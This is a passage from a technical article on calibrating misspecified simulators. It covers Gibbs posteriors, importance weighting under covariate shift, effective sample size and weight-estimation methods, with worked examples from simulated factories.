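| **0.4 to 4** | 11.85 (0.08) | 2.52 (0.04) | 12.77 (0.19) |
| **True value** | 12.17 | 2.24 | 10 |

The first period ends well before the peak, so all of the cooling has to be estimated from a slight slowing of the rise. The simulator fits that slowing well. With the heating rate and peak time in the first row, the simulated temperature stays within 0.1 of the real one from time 0.1 to time 1, while the real temperature climbs from 1.0 to 8.7. But at time 5, when the simulator predicts a peak of 19.4, the object has already cooled to 7.6.

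Extending the period to time 2 reduces the error in the peak temperature from 7.2 to 2.6. It reduces the posterior standard deviation by a larger factor, so the estimate is now 6.8 standard deviations from the true peak, up from 4.7. An engineer who compared only the first two rows could notice that the intervals for the peak hardly overlap, which is a better sign of a problem than the width of either interval.

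Including the peak in the observations, as in the last row, improves the prediction but worsens the estimate of the physical parameter. The simulator now reproduces the peak to within 3 percent, but only with an initial heating rate of 12.77. The true value is 10, and this is the worst of the three estimates.

### Widening the posterior on purpose

An analyst who knows that the simulator is wrong could refuse to let the posterior become so narrow. Woody, Ghaffari and Hund (2019), in *Bayesian Model Calibration for Extrapolative Prediction via Gibbs Posteriors*, propose a way to do this. A Gibbs posterior replaces the likelihood with a loss:

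p(θ | data) ∝ exp(−η L(θ)) π(θ).

π(θ) is the prior, L(θ) measures how badly the simulator fits at θ, for instance by the sum of squared errors, and η is a positive number called the loss scale. If L is the negative log-likelihood and η = 1, this is the ordinary posterior. With η = 0.1, ten observations have the weight of one, and the posterior becomes about three times as wide.

Everything depends on the choice of η. Woody and colleagues select it by simulation, given a prior for θ and an assumed distribution of discrepancies:

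1. Draw a value of θ, a discrepancy function and some noise, and combine them into an artificial data set. Repeat this many times.
2. For a trial value of η, calculate a credible interval from each artificial data set.
3. Count how many intervals contain the θ that produced their data, and adjust η until the share is the intended one, such as 95 percent.

If the analyst expects large and erratic discrepancies, η is small. An earlier method by Brown and Hund sets η from the residuals of the best fit. A wrong simulator tends to be too high over one stretch of inputs and too low over the next, so neighbouring residuals are similar and carry little separate information. The method estimates how many independent observations would carry the same information as the residuals, and scales the likelihood down to match.

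Woody and colleagues tried both methods on the simple machine, with 60 observations and much smaller noise than O'Hagan's. Multiplying their intervals for θ by 6 gives the simulator's range of predictions at an effort of 6, where the real output is 3.00:

| Method | 95 percent interval for θ | Simulator at effort 6 |
|---|---|---|
| **Discrepancy ignored** | 0.56 to 0.57 | 3.36 to 3.42 |
| **Likelihood scaled to independent residuals** | 0.43 to 0.70 | 2.58 to 4.20 |
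| **Gibbs posterior, η chosen by simulation** | 0.58 to 0.70 | 3.48 to 4.20 |

### When the centre is wrong

Scaling the likelihood gives an interval that contains both the true rate and the real output at an effort of 6, but it gives 60 precise measurements the weight of about 1.4 observations. The data also do not show where the interval stops containing the real output. The lower end of the interval is 0.43, and the machine's real output per unit of effort falls below 0.43 at an effort of about 10. Beyond that point the interval misses the real output by a growing amount, because friction keeps the real output below 13 while every line in the posterior keeps rising.

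Lowering η widens the posterior but leaves its centre where it was, because η does not affect which θ has the smallest loss. With a fixed η, a Gibbs posterior narrows onto the best-fitting value as the data grow, just as an ordinary posterior does, so η has to fall if the interval is to keep reaching the true value. In O'Hagan's version of the machine, with efforts from 0.1 to 4, a 95 percent interval would typically reach the true value of 0.65 only if η reduced the sample to the weight of about 7 observations, whether it contained 91 or 91,000.

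The third method in the table gives an interval that contains the true rate and is less than half as wide as the second method's. It could do so because Woody and colleagues gave it information about the friction. They assumed no discrepancy over the lowest third of the efforts and a shift of between 0 and 0.4 over the rest, which resembles the real shortfall. This information moved the centre of the interval to 0.64. An interval of the same width around 0.565 would run from 0.505 to 0.625 and miss the true rate. Woody and colleagues call the example contrived and acknowledge that the method would perform poorly without good prior information about the discrepancy.

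Yet this interval, the most accurate of the three about the physical parameter, gives predictions that miss the output at an effort of 6 by a wide margin if the simulator is used alone. Even after subtracting the largest assumed shift, 0.4, the predictions run from 3.08 to 3.80. Woody and colleagues argue that an analyst who wants a physical parameter for extrapolation need not estimate the discrepancy function. That is reasonable if the parameter will go into another, better model, but not if the same simulator has to make the prediction. They also take the pragmatic view that a true parameter exists insofar as it informs extrapolation, but by that standard the true value for an effort of 6 would be 0.50, not the 0.65 they set out to recover.

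Widening the interval works better when the discrepancy has no systematic direction, because the best-fitting value is then sometimes too high and sometimes too low, and a wider interval reflects that. In a simulation study, Woody and colleagues generated discrepancies that averaged zero and estimated their properties from the data. Intervals meant to contain the true parameter 90 percent of the time did so in 89 to 92 percent of cases with their own method and 86 to 91 percent with the scaled likelihood. Friction, however, only ever reduces the machine's output, so it shifts the fit in the same direction in every experiment. An analyst who knows that direction should use it to adjust the estimate. If the direction is unknown, the analyst will struggle to determine how wide the interval should be.

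Their application to real data shows how much the estimate can depend on the scale η. They calibrated the rate at which the stiffness of the metal tantalum changes with pressure, using nine experiments that each recorded a velocity curve. Without a correction, an analyst could make the uncertainty arbitrarily small by sampling more points from the same curve. The two ways of choosing η gave combined posteriors of similar width but with quite different centres, because they assigned different weights to two experiments with low estimates. Within a single experiment, the scale changes only the width of the posterior, but when experiments disagree, it also determines which of them the combined estimate follows. Nobody knows the true value, so the data cannot show which centre is better.

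*Predictively Oriented Posteriors* (McLatchie, Chérief-Abdellatif and colleagues, 2025) changes the objective instead of rescaling it. An ordinary or Gibbs posterior minimises the average loss of the individual values of θ, so it ends up at the single best one. The paper's posterior minimises the loss of the averaged prediction, which in effect gives each value a weight that reflects the share of the data it describes best. When different values suit different parts of the data, this posterior stays spread out however much data arrive, though it still collapses onto a single value if that value describes everything.

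This is an improvement for a user worried about false confidence, because the remaining spread is a sign of misspecification. But the spread comes from the conditions in the data. As effort rises from 0.1 to 4, the value of θ that makes the simple machine's simulator exact falls from 0.65 to 0.54. Noise aside, a posterior spread over those values would leave out 0.50, the value needed at an effort of 6.

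## Weighting past data towards the new inputs

If the new conditions occur in the calibration data but are rare there, an analyst can give those observations more weight. Hidetoshi Shimodaira developed this method in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, the source of the line-and-cubic example. It does not change the simulator or require further outputs from the new conditions. The analyst only needs to know or estimate how common each input is in the calibration data and how common it will be under the new conditions.

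### The weighted loss

The importance weight of an input x is

w(x) = q1(x) / q0(x).

An input that will be nine times as common as before gets a weight of 9, and one that will be half as common gets a weight of 0.5. Importance-weighted least squares selects the θ that minimises

(1/n) Σᵢ w(Xᵢ) (Yᵢ − r(Xᵢ, θ))².

Averaging one term of this sum over the training inputs and the noise gives

∫ w(x) [σ² + (R(x) − r(x, θ))²] q0(x) dx = ∫ [σ² + (R(x) − r(x, θ))²] q1(x) dx,

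because w(x) q0(x) = q1(x). The right-hand side is E(θ, q1), the expected squared error under the new conditions. For any fixed θ, the weighted average over the old data is therefore an unbiased estimate of the error on the new inputs. This step relies on covariate shift, since the bracket has to be the same function of x before and after. If the machine has worn out in the meantime, the weighted loss estimates the error for a process that no longer exists.

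Suppose the simplified factory has records of 100 orders, 90 for 100 products and 10 for 120. In mass production, 90% of orders will be for 120. The weight is 0.1/0.9 = 0.11 for a small order and 0.9/0.1 = 9 for a large one, so the 90 small orders count as 10 and the 10 large orders count as 90. The weighted fit gives θ = 3.93, the best value for mass production, whereas the unweighted fit gives 3.14.

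Shimodaira proved that these weights are optimal for a misspecified model in large samples. With other weights, the fit generally approaches the best θ for a different mix of inputs. In the factory, the unweighted fit is off by 0.79 minutes per product. With a noise standard deviation of 10 minutes, the weighted fit varies by only about 0.03 minutes from one set of 100 orders to another.

If the simulator is correct, equal weights are best, because all weights lead to the same θ and every observation is equally noisy. Suppose the factory really needs 3 minutes per product in every order. The weighted and unweighted fits then both approach 3, but the weighted fit has 6.3 times the variance because it gives almost no weight to 90 good observations. It would need about 630 orders to match the precision of the unweighted fit with 100.

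### Effective sample size

The statistician Art Owen (2018), in *Monte Carlo*, a set of lecture slides, derives a simple measure of this loss. If n observations have the same variance σ² and fixed weights wᵢ, their weighted mean has the variance σ² Σwᵢ² / (Σwᵢ)². An unweighted mean of m observations has the variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective sample size,

nₑ = (Σᵢ wᵢ)² / Σᵢ wᵢ².

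The effective sample size equals n if all the weights are equal and approaches 1 if a single observation has nearly all the weight. For the 100 orders, it is 100² / (90 × 0.11² + 10 × 9²), or about 12, because the weighted fit depends almost entirely on the ten large orders.

In large samples, nₑ/n approaches 1 divided by the average of w² over the training inputs. Take two normal distributions of equal spread whose means lie d standard deviations apart, and let z be the distance of an input from the training mean in standard deviations. Then w = exp(dz − d²/2). The average of exp(2dz) over a standard normal z is exp(2d²), so the average of w² is exp(−d²) × exp(2d²) = exp(d²). About n·exp(−d²) observations remain:

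| Shift d | Share of the sample that remains | Observations needed to match 100 |
|---|---|---|
| **0.5** | 78% | 128 |
| **1** | 37% | 272 |
| **2** | 1.8% | 5,460 |
| **3** | 0.01% | 810,000 |

If the simulator and the truth are both straight lines, exp(d²) is also exactly the factor by which weighting multiplies the large-sample variance of the predictions.

Weighting loses much less precision if the new inputs lie within the range of the old ones. In the line-and-cubic example, the test inputs are less spread out than the training inputs, and no weight exceeds 3.6. The average of w² is 2.39, so the 100 weighted observations are equivalent to about 42 unweighted ones. According to the large-sample formula, the weighted line's mean squared error exceeds that of the best line by about 0.004, compared with 0.199 for the unweighted line. If the true curve were a straight line, weighting would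 raise the variance from 0.0021 to 0.0038.

The effective sample size shrinks quickly as the number of inputs grows. Maia Polo and Vicente (2020), in *Effective Sample Size, Dimensionality, and Generalization in Covariate Shift Adaptation*, show that if each of k independent inputs shifts by d standard deviations, the effective sample size is a fraction exp(−kd²) of the original. A shift of half a standard deviation leaves 78 percent with one input and 8 percent with ten. They also prove that adding an input can never raise this fraction in large samples, even if the input has no effect on the output. In one experiment where the output depended only on the first input, a decision tree's predictions got worse as they added irrelevant inputs, even though it had a million training points and the true weights.

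This suggests leaving out inputs before weighting. Maia Polo and Vicente tested this on ten real data sets. They padded each with random columns to at least 32 inputs and split it so that less than 1 percent of the sample remained. Trees with a few selected inputs and estimated weights often beat trees with all the inputs and the true weights by large margins. The test favoured selection, because many of the inputs were noise and the comparison used only the splits where the shift did the most damage.

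Leaving out an input that affects the output can also turn covariate shift into a change in the relation between inputs and output, as with the workshop whose records omitted the load. *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift* (2026) therefore considers summaries of the inputs that keep all the information relevant to the output. Weights based on such a summary can give a smaller error on the new inputs than weights based on all the inputs, even if the model is misspecified.

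The effective sample size is only a rough guide. Its derivation assumes the weights are unrelated to the outputs, but Owen points out that they are usually related. *Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026), a study of prediction intervals, compares three shifts for which the formula gives the same effective sample size, 7/16 of the full sample. The actual variance still differs between the shifts, because it also depends on whether the large weights fall on observations with large errors.

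The formula can also be too optimistic for small samples. For two normal distributions with d = 2, the largest contributions to the average of w² come from inputs about four standard deviations above the training mean. Only about one training observation in 30,000 lies that far out. A sample of 100 will almost never contain one, so the observed weights typically give an nₑ of around 10 when the large-sample value is 1.8.

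In one example, Owen simulated a software project with ten tasks of random length to estimate the probability that it would take more than 70 days, which had happened in 2 of 10,000 ordinary runs. When he made all the tasks four times as long on average and corrected for this with weights, his 10,000 runs had an effective size of 4.9, and one run had 43 percent of the weight. When he instead lengthened only the four tasks that determine the finishing date in the original plan, 200,000 runs had an effective size of about 7,470, and the variance was about 1,200 times smaller than with ordinary sampling. Owen could make this change because he chose which runs to make, whereas an engineer with last year's production records has to use the data already collected.

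In a Bayesian calibration, the analyst multiplies each observation's log-likelihood by its weight. Because the weights average about 1, the posterior is roughly as narrow as it would be with n full observations, although the weighted data carry only as much information as nₑ. In the factory example, if the simulator is correct, the posterior variance is about an eighth of what it should be. Multiplying the weighted log-likelihood by nₑ/n, which acts like the loss scale η, roughly corrects the width.

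### Partial weighting

An analyst can trade some of the correction for a larger effective sample. One way is to replace w(x) with w(x)^λ, where λ lies between 0 and 1. Setting λ = 0 gives the unweighted fit, and λ = 1 gives the fully weighted fit. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) credits this idea to Shimodaira as well.

For two normal distributions of equal spread, partial weighting has a simple interpretation. Multiplying q0 by w^λ gives, after rescaling, another normal distribution whose mean has moved the fraction λ of the way towards the new one. The fit therefore approaches the best θ for conditions between the old and the new, and the share of the sample that remains is exp(−λ²d²). With d = 2:

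| Exponent λ | Conditions that the fit suits | Share of the sample that remains |
|---|---|---|
| **0** | The old ones | 100% |
| **0.25** | A quarter of the way to the new ones | 78% |
| **0.5** | Halfway | 37% |
| **0.75** | Three quarters of the way | 11% |
| **1** | The new ones | 1.8% |

The best λ depends on how wrong the simulator is, how noisy the data are and how many observations there are. The usual way to choose such a setting is cross-validation, which tests the candidates on withheld training data. This measures the error for the old inputs, so it favours a λ close to 0. Sugiyama, Krauledat and Müller (2007), in *Covariate Shift Adaptation by Importance Weighted Cross Validation*, correct this bias by multiplying the squared error at each withheld point by w(x). They use the full weight whatever λ they used in the fit, because they want to estimate the error under the new conditions.

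Their proof applies the identity behind the weighted loss a second time. If the analyst withholds one observation, the model fitted to the other n − 1 does not depend on it. The weighted error on the withheld observation therefore has the same average as that model's error on a fresh observation from the new conditions. The argument holds for any loss function, model or fitting method, so it covers simulators that are available only as programs.

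In a test, they fitted straight lines to 150 noisy observations of the curve sin(πx)/(πx). The training inputs had mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5, and the test inputs had mean 2 and standard deviation 0.25. Full weighting leaves about 10 of 150 observations in this case. Over 1,000 repetitions, these were the average test errors, of which noise accounts for 0.0625:

| How λ was chosen | Mean squared test error |
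|---|---|
| **Best λ in each repetition, known only afterwards** | 0.069 |
| **Weighted cross-validation** | 0.077 |
| **Ordinary cross-validation** | 0.356 |

Weighted cross-validation has the same weakness as full weighting, because a few observations with large weights can dominate its error estimate. In the factory, ten large orders would mostly determine the choice of λ.

Zhang, Xie and Zhang (2026), in *Handling covariate shift by model averaging*, fit a linear model with many values of the exponent λ from 0 to 1 and average the results instead of using a single value. They choose the proportions in the average to minimise an estimate of the error on the new inputs. The analyst does not need to know in advance whether the model is correct. If it is misspecified, the average is, in large samples, as accurate as the best possible mixture of these fits. If it is correct, the proportions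 concentrate near λ = 0, provided that the penalty on variance grows with the sample.

These guarantees assume that w has an upper limit, but it has none for two normal distributions with equal spread and different means. The method also scores every mixture by its distance from the fully weighted fit, plus a correction for noise. That fit is unreliable when the effective sample is tiny.

Clipping, a cruder way to limit large weights, replaces every weight above a threshold with the threshold itself. Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues show in *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (2023) that this adds bias but reduces variance. If the threshold rises at a suitable rate as the data accumulate, the bias shrinks to zero and the fit can improve almost as fast as it would with bounded weights.

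### Estimating the weights

The factory's managers may know q1, because they plan the orders. In other applications, the analyst has only a list of inputs from the new conditions, without outputs. Estimating q0 and q1 separately can make the ratio q1/q0 inaccurate, because a density is hard to estimate when there are several inputs, and where q0 is small, a small error in it causes a large error in the ratio.

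Sugiyama, Nakajima and colleagues, in *Direct Importance Estimation with Model Selection and Its Application to Covariate Shift*, estimate the ratio without estimating either density. Their method, the Kullback–Leibler Importance Estimation Procedure (KLIEP), works as follows:

1. Pick up to 100 of the new inputs at random as centres, and place a bell-shaped function of the same width on each.
2. Model w(x) as a sum of these functions, each multiplied by a coefficient that is zero or positive.
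3. Choose the coefficients that make the average of log w(x) over the new inputs as large as possible, on the condition that w(x) averages 1 over the training inputs.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for several widths, each time leaving out part of the new inputs. Keep the width that gives the highest average of log w(x) on the inputs left out.
5. Calculate w at each training input and use these values in the weighted loss.

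Step 3 makes w(x) q0(x) resemble q1(x). The Kullback–Leibler divergence from q1 to w·q0 is a constant minus the average of log w(x) under q1, so maximising that average minimises the divergence. The condition on the training inputs is needed because w·q0 must total 1 to be a probability distribution. Without the condition, the average could grow without limit. The problem has no false local maxima, so a simple hill-climbing program can solve it.

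With only two order sizes, the calculation is easy to do by hand. Let a be the weight of a small order and b that of a large one. KLIEP maximises 0.1 log a + 0.9 log b subject to 0.9a + 0.1b = 1. The solution is a = 0.11 and b = 9, which are the new frequencies divided by the old ones.

Sugiyama, Nakajima and colleagues compared several weighting methods on nine data sets, with 100 training points each. They scaled the test errors so that the unweighted fit had an error of 1. The average error was 0.94 with KLIEP weights and 1.07, worse than no weighting, with weights from separately estimated densities. KLIEP's gain was small, perhaps partly because they fitted flexible models, which have less misspecification to correct than a simulator with a few parameters.

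Another method trains a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. If the two lists are equally long, an input with probability p of being new gets a weight of p/(1 − p), so a probability of 0.9 gives a weight of 9. In the comparison on nine data sets, weights from logistic regression, a standard classifier, averaged 1.06. *Efficient and Provable Algorithms for Covariate Shift* (2025) proves that truncating these weights gives accurate estimates of averages over the new inputs if the logistic model is right and the sample is large enough.

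Sometimes the analyst knows only a few summary figures for the new conditions. *Transportable inference using target population summary statistics under covariate shift* (Sheng, Sun and Huang, 2026) applies entropy balancing to this case. This method finds the weights closest to equal that make the weighted averages of the training inputs match the summary figures. If planners know only that the average order will be for 118 products, the method gives the weights 0.11 and 9 again, because with two order sizes the average determines the share of each.

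In general, the weights are correct if log w(x) is a linear function of the published quantities. For two normal distributions of equal spread, the new mean is enough. In the line-and-cubic example, the spread changes too, so the analyst would also need the average of x².

### Inputs that never occurred

The identity behind the weighted loss holds only if q0(x) is greater than zero wherever q1(x) is, which is called the support condition. If it fails, the weighted loss estimates only the part of the test error that comes from inputs found in the old data, because weighting can't add observations at other inputs.

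Suppose all the recorded orders were for 100 products and nine tenths of future orders will be for 120. Every recorded order then has a weight of 0.1, so the weighted fit still gives θ = 3. With a noise standard deviation of 10 minutes, the weighted loss gives an estimated mean squared error of 10. The actual mean squared error in mass production is about 13,060, because the simulator predicts 360 minutes for large orders that take 480.

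The effective sample size does not reveal the problem, because all the weights are equal and nₑ therefore equals n, as it would with no shift. The average weight gives a warning, since correct weights should average about 1 over the training inputs and these average 0.1. But KLIEP forces the average to be 1, so an analyst who uses it to estimate the weights will not see this warning. Its bell-shaped functions then give weight to whichever training inputs lie closest to the new ones. Analysts therefore need to compare the old and new inputs directly before they trust estimated weights.

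The support condition is also too weak to guarantee a useful result. Two normal distributions always satisfy it, yet a shift of three standard deviations between them leaves the equivalent of one observation in 8,000. Sugiyama, Krauledat and Müller use "weak extrapolation" for prediction in regions with few training points rather than none. Weighting can help there if the sample is large. Beyond the range of the data, predictions depend entirely on the simulator and on what the analyst knows about its errors.

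### When weighting is necessary

Ge and colleagues proved that a correct model with a fixed number of parameters does not need weighting. Their guarantee for the weighted fit requires a limit on w, but the one for the unweighted fit does not. For misspecified models, they proved that no method can beat weighting only in a specially constructed case, so the proof does not show that full weighting is the best choice for a particular factory with 100 records.

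Flexible models, whose complexity can grow with the data, seem to need less correction. Gogolashvili and colleagues studied kernel ridge regression, which fits a smooth curve and penalises roughness. If the available curves include the truth, or can approximate it arbitrarily closely, the unweighted fit approaches the truth whatever the inputs. Otherwise, the fit approaches a different best approximation for each choice of weights, and only the correct weights give the best one for the new inputs. A flexible model can be misspecified in this way if, for example, the truth has a jump and every available curve is smooth.

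This helps explain why some experiments with large neural networks find little benefit from weighting. Simulators are rarely as flexible as these networks, and Kisamori and colleagues include importance weights in their kernel method for calibrating them.

An experiment in *Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Covariate Balance for Prespecified Corrections* (2026) compares weighting only the past errors with weighting the model's fit as well. The model was linear in five inputs, but the truth included the square of the first input, whose mean shifted by 0.8 standard deviations. Weighting for a shift of that size reduces the effective sample to about 53 percent of the original. The study used the sizes of past errors to build intervals meant to contain 90 percent of new outputs. Weighting those errors brought coverage back to about 90 percent but widened the intervals. Weighting the fit as well narrowed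 them and kept the coverage, because the fitted line then suited the new inputs better.

An analyst with enough data could also do without a simulator and estimate R(x) directly from nearby observations. *A Minimax Theory of Nonparametric Regression Under Covariate Shift* (Zamolodtchikov, 2026) shows how fast the error of such an estimate can shrink. The rate depends on the average of q0(X)^(−γ) over the new inputs, which is large if many of them fall where training data are sparse. Let γ* be the value of γ above which this average becomes infinite. Apart from logarithmic factors, the mean squared error shrinks at the rate n^(−γ*) or at the usual rate without covariate shift, whichever is slower.

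For a function with one input and a limited rate of change, the usual convergence rate is n^(−2/3), so a hundred times as much data reduces the error by a factor of about 22. If γ* is 0.25, the same increase reduces it by a factor of only about 3. Zamolodtchikov also considers adding observations from the new conditions. In some cases, the combined data give a faster rate than either the old or the new data alone.

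## A factory simulator calibrated for mass production

A formula gives the straight line that minimises the weighted loss, but no such formula exists for a factory simulator, which can only be run. Kisamori and colleagues combined importance weights with a calibration method for such simulators. They tested the combination on two simulated factories, the assembly line that slows down at 110 products a day and a valve factory with 12 unknown parameters.

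### Calibrating a program that can only be run

Many fitting methods use the gradient, which shows how the error changes when θ changes slightly. A production simulator returns output values but no gradient, as Kisamori (2018) points out in *Intractable Likelihood Regression under Covariate Shift by Kernel Mean Embedding*, an earlier version of the work.

Approximate Bayesian computation needs no gradients. The analyst draws many parameter values from the prior, runs the simulator with each, and keeps the values whose output lies within a chosen tolerance of the data. Rosso and Mayo (2025) explain in *A Review of Diffusion-based Simulation-Based Inference* that the share of values kept falls rapidly as the number of quantities to match grows. With 50 production times to match, the analyst would reject nearly every run.

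The Metropolis–Hastings algorithm takes a random walk through the parameter values and tends to move towards those with a higher likelihood. It needs no gradient either, but the analyst has to know the noise distribution to calculate the likelihood, and rarely does for a real factory. Each step also can't start until the previous simulation finishes.

The method of Kisamori and colleagues uses every run and does not need the distribution of the noise. It works as follows:

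1. Draw m parameter values θ₁, …, θₘ from the prior.
2. Run the simulator with each θⱼ at all n training inputs. This gives m simulated data sets, each a list of n production times.
3. Measure how similar each simulated data set is to the observed one and to the other simulated ones.
4. Turn these similarities into a coefficient cⱼ for each θⱼ.
5. Use the coefficients to select a set of representative parameter values.
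6. Run the simulator at the new inputs with each representative value and average the results.

The runs in step 2 do not depend on each other, so an analyst can spread them over many computers.

The importance weights come in at step 3. The similarity of two lists of production times, A and B, is

k(A, B) = exp(−Σᵢ w(Xᵢ) (Aᵢ − Bᵢ)² / 2h²),

where the constant h sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. A function of this kind is called a kernel. It equals 1 for identical lists and approaches 0 for very different ones. A mismatch on an order size that will be common in mass production reduces the similarity more than the same mismatch on one that will be rare.

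In the simplified factory with 90 orders for 100 products and 10 for 120, the weights reverse the ranking of θ = 3 and θ = 3.93. Ignoring noise, the unweighted sum of squared differences is 144,000 for θ = 3 and about 779,000 for θ = 3.93, so the simulation with θ = 3 is closer to the data. With weights of 0.11 for the orders of 100 products and 9 for the orders of 120, the sums are 1,296,000 and about 93,000, so the simulation with θ = 3.93 is closer.

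Step 4 calculates the coefficients as

c = (G + mδI)⁻¹ k.

Here k lists the similarities between the observed data and each simulated data set, G contains the similarities among the simulated data sets, I is the identity matrix, and δ is a small positive constant that keeps the calculation stable. Multiplying by the inverse reduces the influence of simulations that nearly duplicate one another.

Step 5 is called kernel herding. The coefficients define a smooth function over the parameter values,

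μ(θ) = Σⱼ cⱼ k_Θ(θ, θⱼ),

where k_Θ is a bell-shaped function of the distance between two parameter values. The highest point of μ is the first representative value. After each choice, the algorithm subtracts a bell centred on the chosen value, adds μ again and moves to the highest point of the result. The chosen values therefore gather where μ is high without all being the same.

### What the theorems prove

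A misspecified simulator cannot reproduce noisy data exactly at any parameter value, and earlier theory for this kind of kernel method did not cover data that the simulator cannot produce. Kisamori and colleagues prove two theorems for such data. Let r* be the simulator's outputs at the training inputs under the best weighted least-squares fit. The first theorem shows that, under its assumptions and with unlimited simulations, the method gives the same estimate from the observed data as it would from r*. The second shows that the estimate from m simulations approaches this limit as m grows.

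The kernel represents each data set as a vector of length 1 in an abstract space, and the method can only use the part of the observed vector that lies in the space spanned by the simulated ones. Both theorems assume that this part, the projection, is itself the vector of some simulated data set, so it must also have length 1. But a projection is shorter than the original vector unless the two are identical, so the observed data must equal a simulated data set exactly. Read literally, the assumption therefore fails in the misspecified case for which the theorems were written.

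For a simulator that is linear in θ, this gap is easy to close. At the best weighted fit, Pythagoras' theorem splits the weighted squared distance between the data and any simulation into the distance from the data to r* and the distance from r* to that simulation. The kernel turns this sum into a product, so

k(Y, r(θ)) = a · k(r*, r(θ)),

where a is a number below 1 that does not depend on θ. The projection is then a shortened copy of the vector for r*, and the method still behaves as if it had observed r*, apart from a constant factor that rescaling removes. This covers the straight line fitted to a cubic. For a nonlinear factory simulator the argument holds only approximately, so the evidence there has to come from experiments.

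The second theorem guarantees an error that shrinks at the rate m^(−b/(1+4b)), where b is greater than 1 and is larger when a few patterns account for most of the variation among the simulated data sets. The exponent lies between 1/5 and 1/4 in size, so halving the guaranteed error takes 16 to 32 times as many simulations.

The number of observations, n, stays fixed throughout. Running more simulations brings the method closer to the best weighted fit to those observations, including their noise. If a factory has recorded only one large order and that order happened to take unusually long, the method converges to parameters that reproduce the delay.

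The limiting distribution of θ is the prior restricted to the parameter values whose outputs at the training inputs equal r*, so it is not an ordinary posterior either. If only one value qualifies, the distribution has no spread, however few or noisy the observations are. The spread therefore does not measure the uncertainty that comes from limited data. Kisamori and colleagues use it for sensitivity analysis, because if the generated values of a parameter vary widely, its exact value matters little for reproducing the best-fitting outputs.

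### The assembly factory

Kisamori and colleagues first tried the method on the straight line and the cubic curve, with 100 noisy observations. With few simulations, it predicted better than Metropolis–Hastings at each of three settings.

They built the assembly line in WITNESS, a commercial package for simulating production. For orders of fewer than 110 products, they generated the "real" production times by running the simulator with a mean processing time of 2 at the assembly machine and 5 at the inspection machine. For larger orders, they used means of 3.5 and 7. They kept the two variances at 0.5 and 1. The training data covered 50 order sizes centred on 100 products, with noise added to the production times. The test orders were centred on 120 products. The prior allowed any mean from 0 to 5 for assembly and from 0 to 10 for inspection.

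Without weights, the average of the generated parameter values was close to the true values for small orders, and adding weights moved it close to the true values for large orders. Averaged over 10 trials, the weighted method also predicted mass production more accurately than Metropolis–Hastings when both had few simulations. Each simulation took about two seconds, so needing fewer of them matters in practice.

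The comparison with Metropolis–Hastings does not test the weighting, because Kisamori and colleagues gave both methods the same importance weights. They also gave Metropolis–Hastings the true noise distribution, which the kernel method did not have. But they used the simplest form of the algorithm, and a typical proposal changed each parameter by only about 0.03, so a walk that starts far from the best values needs many runs to reach them. A better-designed random walk might have narrowed the gap between the two methods.

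### The valve factory

The second factory makes valves in six processes: cutting metal pipes into pieces, coating, inspection, hardening, grinding and cleaning. The simulator includes worker breaks, batches of different sizes and pieces that return for a second coating. Machines in each process break down at random. The 12 parameters are the mean time between failures and the typical repair time for each process.

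The two regimes differ only in the mean time between failures at inspection, which is 70 for orders of fewer than 140 valves and 50 for larger orders. The training data were 50 order sizes centred on 130, and the test orders were centred on 160. The method used 400 parameter values from the prior. One evaluation of the simulator took about three seconds. If an evaluation covers a single order size, running all 400 values at all 50 sizes took about 17 hours of computing.

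The root mean squared error on the test orders was 148 with weighting and 1,640 without. These are some of the estimates, averaged over 10 trials, with standard deviations between trials in brackets:

| Parameter | True value | Without weights | With weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Inspection, time between failures** | 70, then 50 | 70.9 (7.6) | 54.5 (6.2) |
| **Inspection, repair time** | 20 | 18.9 (0.8) | 22.1 (2.2) |
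| **Sawing, time between failures** | 100 | 104.6 (4.4) | 99.4 (6.1) |
| **Coating, time between failures** | 200 | 181.2 (7.9) | 181.2 (7.5) |
| **Coating, repair time** | 10 | 7.1 (0.3) | 7.9 (0.1) |

The weighted method identified the parameter that had changed and moved its estimate most of the way to the new value. At inspection, the estimated repair time and time between failures are both slightly too long, so the errors partly cancel in their ratio, which is 22.1/54.5 = 0.41 compared with the true 20/50 = 0.40. This ratio largely determines how much production time the failures take up, so the predictions can be more accurate than the individual estimates. The cancellation doesn't help an engineer who wants to know how often the inspection machine breaks down.

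### What the factory experiments can support

The improvement is large, but the design of the experiments favours weighting. Kisamori and colleagues generated the truth in each regime by running the simulator itself with fixed parameters, so some value of θ makes the simulator exactly right for large orders, and the prior includes it. The simulator is misspecified only because it cannot switch from one setting to the other. Any observation above the threshold is therefore evidence about the θ that is right for every other order above it. In a real factory, overload might slow the work a little more with each additional product, and parameters fitted to orders of about 115 would then be wrong for orders of 130.

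An engineer who knew that the behaviour changed at 110 products could also have fitted the simulator to the larger orders alone. The advantage of weighting is that no one has to know where the change occurs. However, the method needs weights, which Kisamori and colleagues calculated from the true input distributions instead of estimating them.

The number of large orders available to the method depends on how one reads the stated spread of the inputs, which is 10 for the assembly factory. The paper defines the second number in its notation as a variance, which would make the standard deviation of the training orders about 3.2. Only about one order in 1,300 would then reach 110 products, and a sample of 50 would contain none in 96 percent of cases. All the weight would go to orders from the old regime. The weighted estimate did move to the new parameters, which it could not have done with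 such a sample.

If 10 is the standard deviation, about 8 of the 50 orders reach 110 products, which agrees better with the results. The same reasoning applies to the valve factory's stated spread of 15. About 12 or 13 training orders would be for 140 valves or more if 15 is the standard deviation, whereas 78 percent of samples would have no orders that large if it is the variance. The unweighted estimate of 70.9 is still a little surprising if 15 is the standard deviation, because a quarter of the training orders would come from the regime with the value 50, which should pull the estimate below 70.

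With a standard deviation of 10, the training and test means in the assembly factory are two standard deviations apart. The large-sample formula for the effective sample size gives 50 × exp(−4) = 0.9 observations. The effective size of an actual sample is larger, because the formula includes rare orders, mostly for around 140 products, that have very large weights. A sample of 50 has only about a 7 percent chance of including even one order above 130.

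For 50 orders spaced as in a typical normal sample, the effective size is between 6 and 7. The 8 orders of 110 products or more carry about 79 percent of the total weight, and the largest order alone carries about a third. For the valve factory, the formula gives an effective size of about 2.5 observations, and a typical sample gives about 5.

The larger figure is partly misleading, since it is larger only because the most relevant observations are missing. About 16 percent of mass-production orders in the assembly factory exceed 130 products, and a typical training sample has no order that large. The missing orders did no harm here because the simulated factory behaves the same way at 115 products as at 135.

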